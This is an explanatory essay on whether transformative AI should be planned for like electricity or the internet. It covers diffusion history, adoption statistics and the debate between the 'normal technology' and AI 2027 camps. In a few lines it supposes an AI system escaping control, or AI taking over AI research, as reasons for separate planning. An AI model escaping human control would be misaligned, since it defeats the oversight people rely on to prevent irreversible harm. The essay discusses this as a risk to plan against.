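# Why planning for transformative AI is treated as distinct from planning for electricity or the internet

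## What is a general-purpose technology, and what is meant by transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI has not yet had an effect that large. Governments, AI companies and researchers are already planning for transformative AI, but they disagree about what kind of planning it needs.

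One camp puts AI in the same class as electricity, computers and the internet, which remade whole economies over decades while people, firms and legislatures adjusted. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their use of "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades because deployment is slow, and that people can keep control through ordinary institutions.

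The other camp, whose position might be called the abnormal technology view, thinks AI will probably improve itself and act on its own to a degree that makes past technologies a poor guide. They want governments to prepare for a harder scenario, in which very capable AI arrives soon and quickly and may be difficult to control. They think it reckless to prepare only for the milder scenario, in which AI turns out to be like electricity.

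So a good deal hangs on how electricity actually spread, and on why it took as long as it did.

### Three marks

The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which appeared in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995, gave general-purpose technologies their standard definition. Such a technology has three marks:

- Pervasiveness: most sectors of the economy can use it.
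- Scope for improvement: it keeps getting better and cheaper for a long time after its introduction.
- Innovational complementarities: progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

A general-purpose technology is valuable largely because it makes other inventions possible, and its benefits arrive slowly because those inventions take time to develop. Electric motors saved factory owners some fuel, but the larger gains came from new machines and buildings that only made sense once motors existed. People had to invent these separately in each industry.

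The category has unclear boundaries. Later economists extended it to waterwheels, railways, lasers and even the factory system, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, doubted that there had been so many separate revolutions. AI plausibly has all three features, but we can infer little from this about how fast it will spread, because steam and the internet have them too and spread at very different rates.

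### Four stages, with electricity as the example

Much confusion about the speed of AI comes from running together four things that Narayanan and Kapoor keep apart.

- **Invention** is the development of a new method. For electricity this was the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into current, and the motor, which turns current back into motion.
- **Innovation** is the development of products that people can use. Thomas Edison built central generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Edison was selling current within a year, and a year after that the first electric motors were driving factory machinery.
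- **Adoption** is one user's decision to use the product. The first all-electric textile mill, which Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, identifies as the Columbia Cotton Mill in South Carolina, began running on power from a nearby river in 1894.
- **Diffusion** is the social process by which use spreads, including the changes in firms, laws and habits that this requires. Electricity's share of the power in American manufacturing rose from about 10 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 1930.

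Thirteen years passed between Edison's stations and that first mill, and another thirty-six before electricity supplied most of the factory power it would ever supply. For AI, a new kind of language model is an invention, and a coding assistant built on it is an innovation. A company can adopt the assistant in an afternoon, but reorganising the company around it is diffusion. The normal technology view rests on the claim that diffusion will stay slow however fast invention and innovation become. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, which would mean that a sudden advance in a laboratory is not an emergency.

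### The dynamo

The best-known evidence for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work, and a repair in one department could stop the whole plant. When owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement. In what engineers called "group drive", a motor turned a section of shafting, which drove a cluster of machines. This saved some energy, but energy made up only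 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, according to an estimate that Damron cites, so the saving was too small to transform the business.

The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and removed the need for overhead shafts and belts. Without that weight, factories could be light, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order of the work so that materials moved straight through. Managers could shut down one department and leave the rest running. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the greater output from each unit of capital and labour mattered more than the energy saved.

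Nearly all of this required a new building, and most owners already had one that worked. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to this, since scrapping a serviceable steam- or water-powered plant did not pay. Electricity was also expensive at first, and rates fell substantially only after 1914–17, as large regional utilities replaced small local generators. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built new plants and designed them for electricity from the start.

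The effect on productivity was abrupt. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In American manufacturing, it had been below 1 percent a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929, some forty years after Edison's first central stations, it was more than 5 percent a year, and it increased in thirteen of the fourteen major industry groups.

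David (2000) concluded in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind, and that putting all of these in place typically takes decades.

### How far the dynamo story holds up

David's account has become standard, and people who argue that AI is a normal technology rely on it heavily, but it needs some qualification.

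Electricity was only one cause of the 1920s productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped with the First World War, and Congress then kept it low by law. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before, which pushed firms to get more out of each worker. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and higher wages. Studies that Damron reviews credit electrification with a quarter to a half of manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s.

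A more serious challenge is evidence that the delay came from limited access to cheap electricity, not from factories needing decades to learn how to use it. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses data from large American cities between 1890 and 1940 to compare industries that used a lot of energy with industries that used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and far from them. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead by 1900, and within ten years of electricity's arrival they had changed their mix of capital, skills and occupations. If learning had caused the delay, even these industries should have gained slowly. The long lag reappears in the same data when the comparison ignores location.

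Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 show a similar pattern. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Electrified factories were more often within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant and more often owned by corporations, which could raise money more easily than partnerships or sole owners. Sunk investment also mattered, as factories with water power were slower to switch than those with steam.

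The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If the bottleneck was reorganisation, AI will probably face it too. If it was wires and finance, AI should avoid much of the delay, because it reaches customers over an internet they already have. The evidence seems to support each explanation in part. Fiszbein and colleagues measured relative gains in the industries that stood to gain most from cheap power, so learning may still have been slow elsewhere. But their result does weaken the inference from "electricity took forty years" to "AI will take decades".

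The length of the lag also varied between countries. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to the advantage of a follower, which can copy a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. They explicitly warn against predicting the computer's future from the dynamo's history, because that future depends on decisions people have yet to make.

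The milder scenario also had drawbacks. In the factories Damron studied, average wages rose with electrification, but the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay in the statistics is a measurement artefact. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) note in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a general-purpose technology requires heavy spending on things that national accounts measure badly, such as training, new procedures and redesigned products.

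Suppose a factory employs 100 people who make 100 machines a year. One year, the owner takes ten of them off the line to redesign the plant. Output drops to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But those ten people have produced a better way of running the factory, which nobody records as output. The next year, all 100 return to the line and make 115 machines. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent, which overstates the gain because some of the extra output is a return on the redesign, an asset that was never counted as an input. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

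When Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this correction for computer hardware and software, they found that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level. In the working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) also looked for the effect in AI and found that it was small but growing at the time.

Weak productivity figures in a technology's early years are therefore poor evidence for or against it, because a technology that was going to disappoint would produce much the same figures at the start as one that was going to succeed.

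### Measuring how fast technologies spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, including electricity, in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lags varied widely. A draft of the same paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39, and more than half of the variation was between technologies. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, and this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, so digital networks cannot be the only reason for it.

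*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, but it falls from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000.

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, averaged here over rich and poor countries. It does not include the time a country then needs to put the technology to full use. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies, once they had a technology, used it only 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies did. The drop to 15 years therefore supports the expectation that AI will arrive quickly almost everywhere, but it is much weaker support for expecting AI to transform economies quickly.

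For the spread of a technology within one population, the traditional model is the logistic curve. If *A* is the share of potential users who have adopted by time *t*, then

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the share that adopts in the long run, *t*₀ is the moment when adoption reaches half of *K*, and *r* sets the speed. The curve is S-shaped. At first adoption grows by a proportion of roughly *r* each year, as users copy other users, and then it slows as the supply of non-users runs out.

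If *K* is 100 percent, the formula can be rearranged as ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀), so the left-hand side rises by *r* every year. It equals ln(1/9) at 10 percent adoption and ln(9) at 90 percent. The difference is ln(81), about 4.39, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/*r* years. That is about 29 years with *r* = 0.15 and about 7 with *r* = 0.6.

The same arithmetic gives a rough speed for electricity. A rise from 10 to 80 percent of American factory power in thirty years implies an *r* of about 0.12. The textile mills Damron studied went from 5 percent using electricity in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926, which implies about 0.22. Each estimate uses only two points on a curve, so neither is precise. The last column of the table shows how far adoption gets if a legislature starts work on a law at 10 percent adoption and spends five years on it.

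| Speed (*r*) | 10% to 50% | 10% to 90% | Adoption after five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 (US factory power) | 18 years | 37 years | 17% |
| 0.15 | 15 years | 29 years | 19% |
| 0.22 (North Carolina mills) | 10 years | 20 years | 25% |
| 0.6 | 4 years | 7 years | 69% |

The rows differ only in the technology's speed. At the speeds of electrification, the law arrives before most potential users have started using the technology, but at 0.6 most of them have already built it into their work by then.

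A known weakness of the logistic curve is that it tracks how many users a technology has but not how much they use it. A firm where one clerk consults a chatbot once a week counts the same as a firm that has reorganized all its work around AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow a logistic path once the measure includes intensity of use. For AI the gap between the two measures is wide, and much of the disagreement about how fast it is spreading comes from which measure people choose.

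### What "transformative" means

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 described it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He defined it by its effect on the world and did not specify what capabilities it would need.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found this and rival definitions too vague, and proposed three levels.

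| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, across most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | As above, and extreme enough to alter the measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

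Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for AI with an impact only as large as electricity's. Karnofsky uses the same term for AI that would reach the highest level of impact in their scheme. His sense is the one that matters for planning, since hardly anyone in the dispute denies that AI could become as important as electricity.

All three levels involve change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity qualifies because hospitals and trade depend on it, and removing it now would very likely kill large numbers of people. Irreversibility in this sense is not bad in itself and does not set AI apart. The narrower worry about AI is that people might make a disastrous mistake with it that they cannot undo.

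Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that no single technology has clearly caused a top-level change by itself. The industrial revolution took a cluster of technologies and social conditions that suited them. This seems to be a reason to doubt that AI could cause such a change, though they suggest that AI may be a method that generates its own cluster, from language processing to robotics. They also note that AI might reach the scale of electricity in far less time than electricity took, because it can be added to existing computer systems. AI could then cause severe disruption even if its effects were no larger than electricity's, because entrepreneurs might struggle to create new work as quickly as AI displaced people from their old jobs.

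### Strong AGI, and where the two camps part

"Strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) describes an ability, while "transformative AI" describes an effect. People use "AGI" in so many senses that arguments about it are often unproductive. In November 2025, leading figures from both camps agreed on a definition of strong AGI in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

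They use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work on its own and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as top humans. Such AI could do virtually all the cognitive work those people do, but faster and cheaper. Their shorthand for it is "humans in the cloud".

With the term defined, the two sides agreed that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, but that strong AGI within the next decade would not be. Before strong AGI, when AI takes over one task, people move to another, and when it speeds up one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Firms hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them. People adjusted to every earlier technology because they were still better than machines at something else. Strong AGI would, by definition, also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

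When factories adopted electric motors, engineers and managers had to work out the single-storey layout themselves. AI with the abilities of the best engineers and managers could do much of that kind of redesign itself. It would still need buildings, permits and customers who trusted it, so there would still be a delay, but the part caused by human learning might shrink a great deal.

The camps disagree about whether strong AGI is coming and how anyone would build it. Those in the *AI 2027* camp see present systems as forerunners of strong AGI. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research, and they think strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade. At the time of the essay, their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a laboratory can produce strong AGI by scaling up language models. They see it as a property of a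 system and its surroundings together, so developers would have to learn from real-world deployment, which would limit their pace. They concede that their framework would have failed if strong AGI arrived within ten years.

The agreement is less clear-cut than the two conditionals suggest. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team says that AI may stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if systems match top humans at most jobs for some years before they match them at nearly all. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework could stay useful if strong AGI came about gradually. AI that works unattended for long stretches but still fails at some things people find easy would not clearly fit either conditional, and a government might have to make its most important decisions while AI is at that stage.

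The case for separate planning therefore does not stand or fall with a date for strong AGI. It rests on three claims about how AI may differ from electricity:

- AI may arrive too fast. Electrification gave American institutions roughly a generation to adjust. A technology that spread several times faster, or that took over part of the reorganising, would leave them a few years.
- AI may act harmfully, or people may use it to do harm, before it has spread. Slow diffusion offers protection against harms that grow with the number of users. It offers much less against a single system that escapes control or a small group that builds a weapon.
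- Mistakes may be irreversible. With earlier technologies, societies mostly learned from accidents and wrote the rules afterwards. That method requires a society that survives the accident and still has the power to change course.

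## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

Generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code, as ChatGPT does) has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But it may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use, and its effects on jobs and productivity look small so far. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow pace to continue because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology.

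### The case for slow diffusion

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor begin with uses in which mistakes hurt people. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these still use regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

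They attribute much of this lag to safety concerns. The health-records company Epic offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. That input predicted sepsis well in old records, but it doesn't help a physician who has not yet noticed the sepsis. Such errors are hard to spot in a complex model, so hospitals have good reason to move slowly, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often make them.

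Ordinary office work also presents obstacles to AI adoption. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that employees have learned it on the job and nobody has written it down. AI developers cannot train a model on this unwritten knowledge, so they may have to learn the needs of each sector, and sometimes each firm, separately. A capable AI system may also be too unreliable to use. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten can do well in a demonstration, but it makes too many mistakes to work as a travel agent. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to GPT-4's reported score in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, because legal work differs from answering exam questions.

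Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars follow a similar loop, in which better software lets the car drive in harder conditions, and the data from those drives improves the software. But unlike a lost game of chess, a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time, and the process took more than two decades. They expect many valuable applications to resemble driving more than chess. They add that AI will need experiments on people and institutions to advance knowledge in medicine or economic policy, and that societies should not let developers scale up such experiments quickly.

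### Counting users and counting hours

For ordinary work, the essay relies on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). In August 2024 they surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 through an online panel, and weighted the answers to match the government's monthly labour survey. About 39 percent used generative AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor round to 40, but most users did so only occasionally. Based on how often and how long people said they used it, Bick and colleagues estimated that workers used AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours.

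To convert hours of use into productivity gains, they assumed that AI makes people 25 percent more productive while they use it, the median result of five randomised studies. Multiplying 0.5 and 3.5 by 25 percent gives a rise in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. This would be a one-time gain at a given level of use, and it would become a yearly gain only if use kept growing. The economists also warn that results from small studies may not hold across the economy.

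According to the same survey, generative AI spread faster than the internet or the PC. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.5 percent of people used generative AI. The internet had reached 20 percent two years after its commercial opening, and the PC had reached 20 percent after three years. The gap was much smaller at work. In a February 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues reported that 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job in 1984, three years after the launch of the IBM PC, and that 27 percent used generative AI for theirs in 2024. Most of AI's lead therefore came from use at home, where a PC was expensive and ChatGPT was free.

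A technology can have more users than another and still take up fewer working hours. In an invented example, two offices each have 100 people who work eight hours a day. In the first, 25 people use a PC for four hours a day. In the second, 27 people use a chatbot for half an hour a day. The chatbot has slightly more users, but PC use takes up 100 of the first office's 800 daily working hours, or 12.5 percent, and chatbot use takes up 13.5 of the second office's 800, or 1.7 percent.

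Real chatbot use was roughly this light. In the revised survey, 32 percent of those who used AI at work used it for an hour or more on the days they used it, and 21 percent used it for less than 15 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that by some measures AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC. This is a plausible guess, because they give no figure for the hours people spent on early PCs.

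*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that hours of use are a poor guide to a technology's importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed retailing. Hours of human use also miss the work an AI agent does unattended. If someone spends five minutes giving an agent a day's work, a survey of this kind records only those five minutes. This gap will probably grow as agents improve.

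Later revisions also raised the estimates of AI adoption. The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in the journal Management Science in 2026 puts use in late 2024 at 45 percent of working-age adults, and finds that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. The figures Narayanan and Kapoor used now look somewhat low, though there is still a wide gap between how many people use AI and how many hours they spend using it.

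### Use at work since 2024

The same economists have repeated their survey every quarter. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's website, gives the share of workers who use AI for their job. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds figures for weekly use, hours of use and time saved. The table covers the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, though the dates for the last two rows are approximate.

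| Measure | Start | Latest | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers who use AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 36% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| Work hours with help from AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 38% |

Hours of AI use grew faster than the number of users, so the average user now spends more time using it. The starting figure of 4.1 percent is also above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. The last row is the least certain because workers estimate their own time savings.

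The logistic curve from the previous section gives a rough idea of the speed. If everyone eventually uses AI at work, the growth in the first row implies an *r* of about 0.29, or 0.40 if measured from the dip to 31.0 percent in late 2024. At those rates, going from 10 to 90 percent of workers takes 11 to 15 years. Electricity's share of factory power measures how much firms used it, so it is fairer to compare it with the share of work hours in which workers use AI. For that share, *r* is 0.26 to 0.30, against 0.12 for electricity in American factories and 0.22 in North Carolina's textile mills. By this measure, AI is spreading about twice as fast as electricity did nationally, and workers would be using it in half of all work hours in nine or ten years.

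These are extrapolations from less than two years of data, and nobody knows what share of work hours AI will eventually reach. They don't quite match what either camp expected. Ten years is a short time for a legislature or a school system to adapt, but it is much slower than scenarios in which AI remakes the economy before 2030.

Firms report less use than workers do. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a nationally representative Census Bureau survey of US firms from November 2025 to January 2026. Only 18 percent of firms used AI in any business function, but they employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was 50 to 60 percent. Among firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing.

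Surveys of workers in the same months gave much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent figure for firms with the 41 percent of workers who reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026 found that half used AI at work but only 13 percent used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). The figures for firms and workers differ partly because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and partly because employees use AI at firms that don't officially use it.

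AI use is also limited within many occupations. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent. The paper calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People with nearly identical jobs differ a great deal in whether they use AI, which suggests that the tools' abilities are not the only thing limiting use.

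### Jobs and wages

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment should be falling in the jobs where AI can do most of the tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that effects on the labour market so far "appear small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come.

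The evidence of harm is strongest for young workers, but economists disagree about it. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports signs that AI is harming the youngest workers in exposed occupations most. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from another Stanford institute, says AI may explain part of the hard job market for new graduates but has probably had little effect on overall employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature.

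One official study suggests the opposite. Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, looked for AI's effects in the bureau's industry accounts. In their main model, AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, but the results were less robust when they changed an assumption about when AI became widespread. A finding this sensitive to one modelling choice should not carry much weight, and the same caution probably applies to some of the studies that find harm.

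There is even less evidence on wages. Bick and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who found fewer vacancies and slower wage growth in occupations whose core tasks generative AI could do. Job openings and pay can change before employment does, because a firm can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss people.

The Census survey may help explain why the totals show little effect. Of the firms that used AI, two thirds used it to help people with tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs because of it. But Bonney and colleagues also found that employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into their business functions or invested in it as part of their operations. They found no such decline where employees only used AI for tasks, after accounting for the firm's own use. This is a correlation, and firms in trouble may turn to AI to save money. Still,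 the pattern fits the history of the electric motor, in which the large effects came from reorganisation, so small effects today are weak evidence of small effects later.

### Productivity, and the boom in data centres

US labour productivity has been growing well, which people can cite as evidence of AI's effect. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when earlier spending on reorganisation starts to raise productivity.

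Two findings count against this reading. Carollo and colleagues note that the pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI had spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while total factor productivity, corrected for how hard firms were working their existing staff and machines, rose by only 0.07 percent. The gain in output per hour therefore came almost entirely from more equipment and more intensive use of what firms already had. The J-curve makes early productivity figures hard to interpret in either direction, but if earlier investment in AI has begun to raise productivity, the effect does not yet appear in the corrected measure.

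Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, separates AI's effect on spending from its effect on productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate how much the data-centre boom had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumed that firms imported three quarters of this, mostly as computers. Imports don't add to US GDP, so that left about 0.3 percent, and the model estimated that GDP rose by about the same amount. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raised the estimate to 0.6 percent.

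Building a data centre raises GDP whether or not anyone's work changes afterwards, so that growth does not show that AI is spreading. Furman sees small signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the simulation.

Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Furman's rough estimate from July that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity since the end of 2019. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year over that period, or about 14 percent in total, so AI's share would be small. Furman sorted firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI. Most have not really adopted it. Perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to use it and have gained a great deal. Furman expects annual productivity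 growth to rise from about 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent as others follow, which would be a large change by historical standards but far below the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

Workers' own estimates of the time they save would imply a bigger effect than Furman's. In 2025 Bick and colleagues calculated that saving 1.4 percent of work hours could raise productivity by 1.1 percent. By the same ratio, today's savings of 2.2 percent would raise it by about 1.7 percent, more than three times Furman's half a point. But workers may overestimate the time they save, or spend it on things that don't add to output, such as longer breaks or extra revisions.

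### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. This objection is about AI that people already use, so the surveys can test part of it.

A hospital adopting a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the software to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what the plan overlooks without anyone's permission. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. On this account, the 50 predictive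 systems are outdated technology from the 2010s, and doctors, lawyers and officials have adopted a different kind of AI without waiting for their institutions.

The Census data partly support this, since Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in firms that had not adopted it. But institutions seem to matter more than the AI Futures Project allows. In the 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues, 27 percent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. Of these, 83 percent used it, compared with 7 percent of those who reported no encouragement. These figures imply that about four in five people who used AI at work were encouraged to do so by their employer. However, employers may encourage AI mainly where it is already useful.

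The figures for doctors and lawyers also count users, and such counts don't measure how much an organization has changed. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has really adopted AI, and care may well improve as a result. But the doctor still examines the patient and signs the prescription, and the hospital works as it did before.

Bold adopters can set the pace for everyone only if they also gain enough of an advantage to force others to follow. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts that weighs the case for slow diffusion, suggests that nimble start-ups or lightly regulated countries might outcompete cautious ones, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better, although this may be because well-run firms adopt more of everything. Such competition could work quickly in software or advertising,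 but it would work slowly in hospitals and hardly at all in courts, which do not lose business to courts that adopt AI sooner.

*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), published in a historian of technology's newsletter, How to Think About Technology, describes AI adoption so far as normal and even boring. Early adopters show what a tool can do, others try it, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. The AI Futures Project could accept nearly all of this as a description of most people, but its stronger claim is that most people are not the adopters who matter. It worries about AI companies, governments and armed forces, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. If one official took a country's tariff rates from a chatbot, the effect would be enormous even though the hours of use would be negligible. National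 averages of AI use cannot rule out that kind of influence, and this argument seems the better of the project's two about present AI.

The AI Futures Project's answer on self-driving cars concerns future systems, though they need not be strong AGI. It argues that AI was slow to learn driving because it needed far more data than a person does, which could change. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so driving evidently doesn't require two decades of practice. This is a fair point about learning, but it is less persuasive about demonstrating safety. However quickly a system learns to drive, its makers still have to show that it rarely kills anyone, and measuring the rate of such rare events takes a great many miles.

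### Strong AGI as a skilled newcomer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that strong AGI, specifically, would avoid most of these delays because, unlike an ordinary technology, it would not need people to learn how to use it or decide to use it. In his view, it would enter the labour market like a highly educated immigrant, taking existing jobs and learning them as any new employee would. Employers would not have to redesign the work or retrain their staff, and hiring would take weeks. If employers were reluctant, strong AGI could found its own companies.

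In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes (2025) thinks economists miss this because they picture AI as a machine that automates tasks. Byrnes considers a growing population a better comparison, since it produces more goods and also creates more demand for them. One commenter objected that people are the final consumers of what an economy makes, so AI systems could not simply take their place in the comparison. Byrnes replied that AI systems might spend on large projects, such as curing cancer, and that an economy can run on such projects as well as on films and cars.

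Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that firms would still have to evaluate agents and fit them into their work, and that diffusion would take decades even after a company announced AGI. Some jobs require permission as well as skill. For example, an AI system could not fully replace a medical researcher unless society let it run large experiments on patients, and they think society should refuse.

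In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites radiology as a warning from recent history. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously surpass them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan doubts that any particular skill explains this and suggests that a job may be more than the sum of its tasks.

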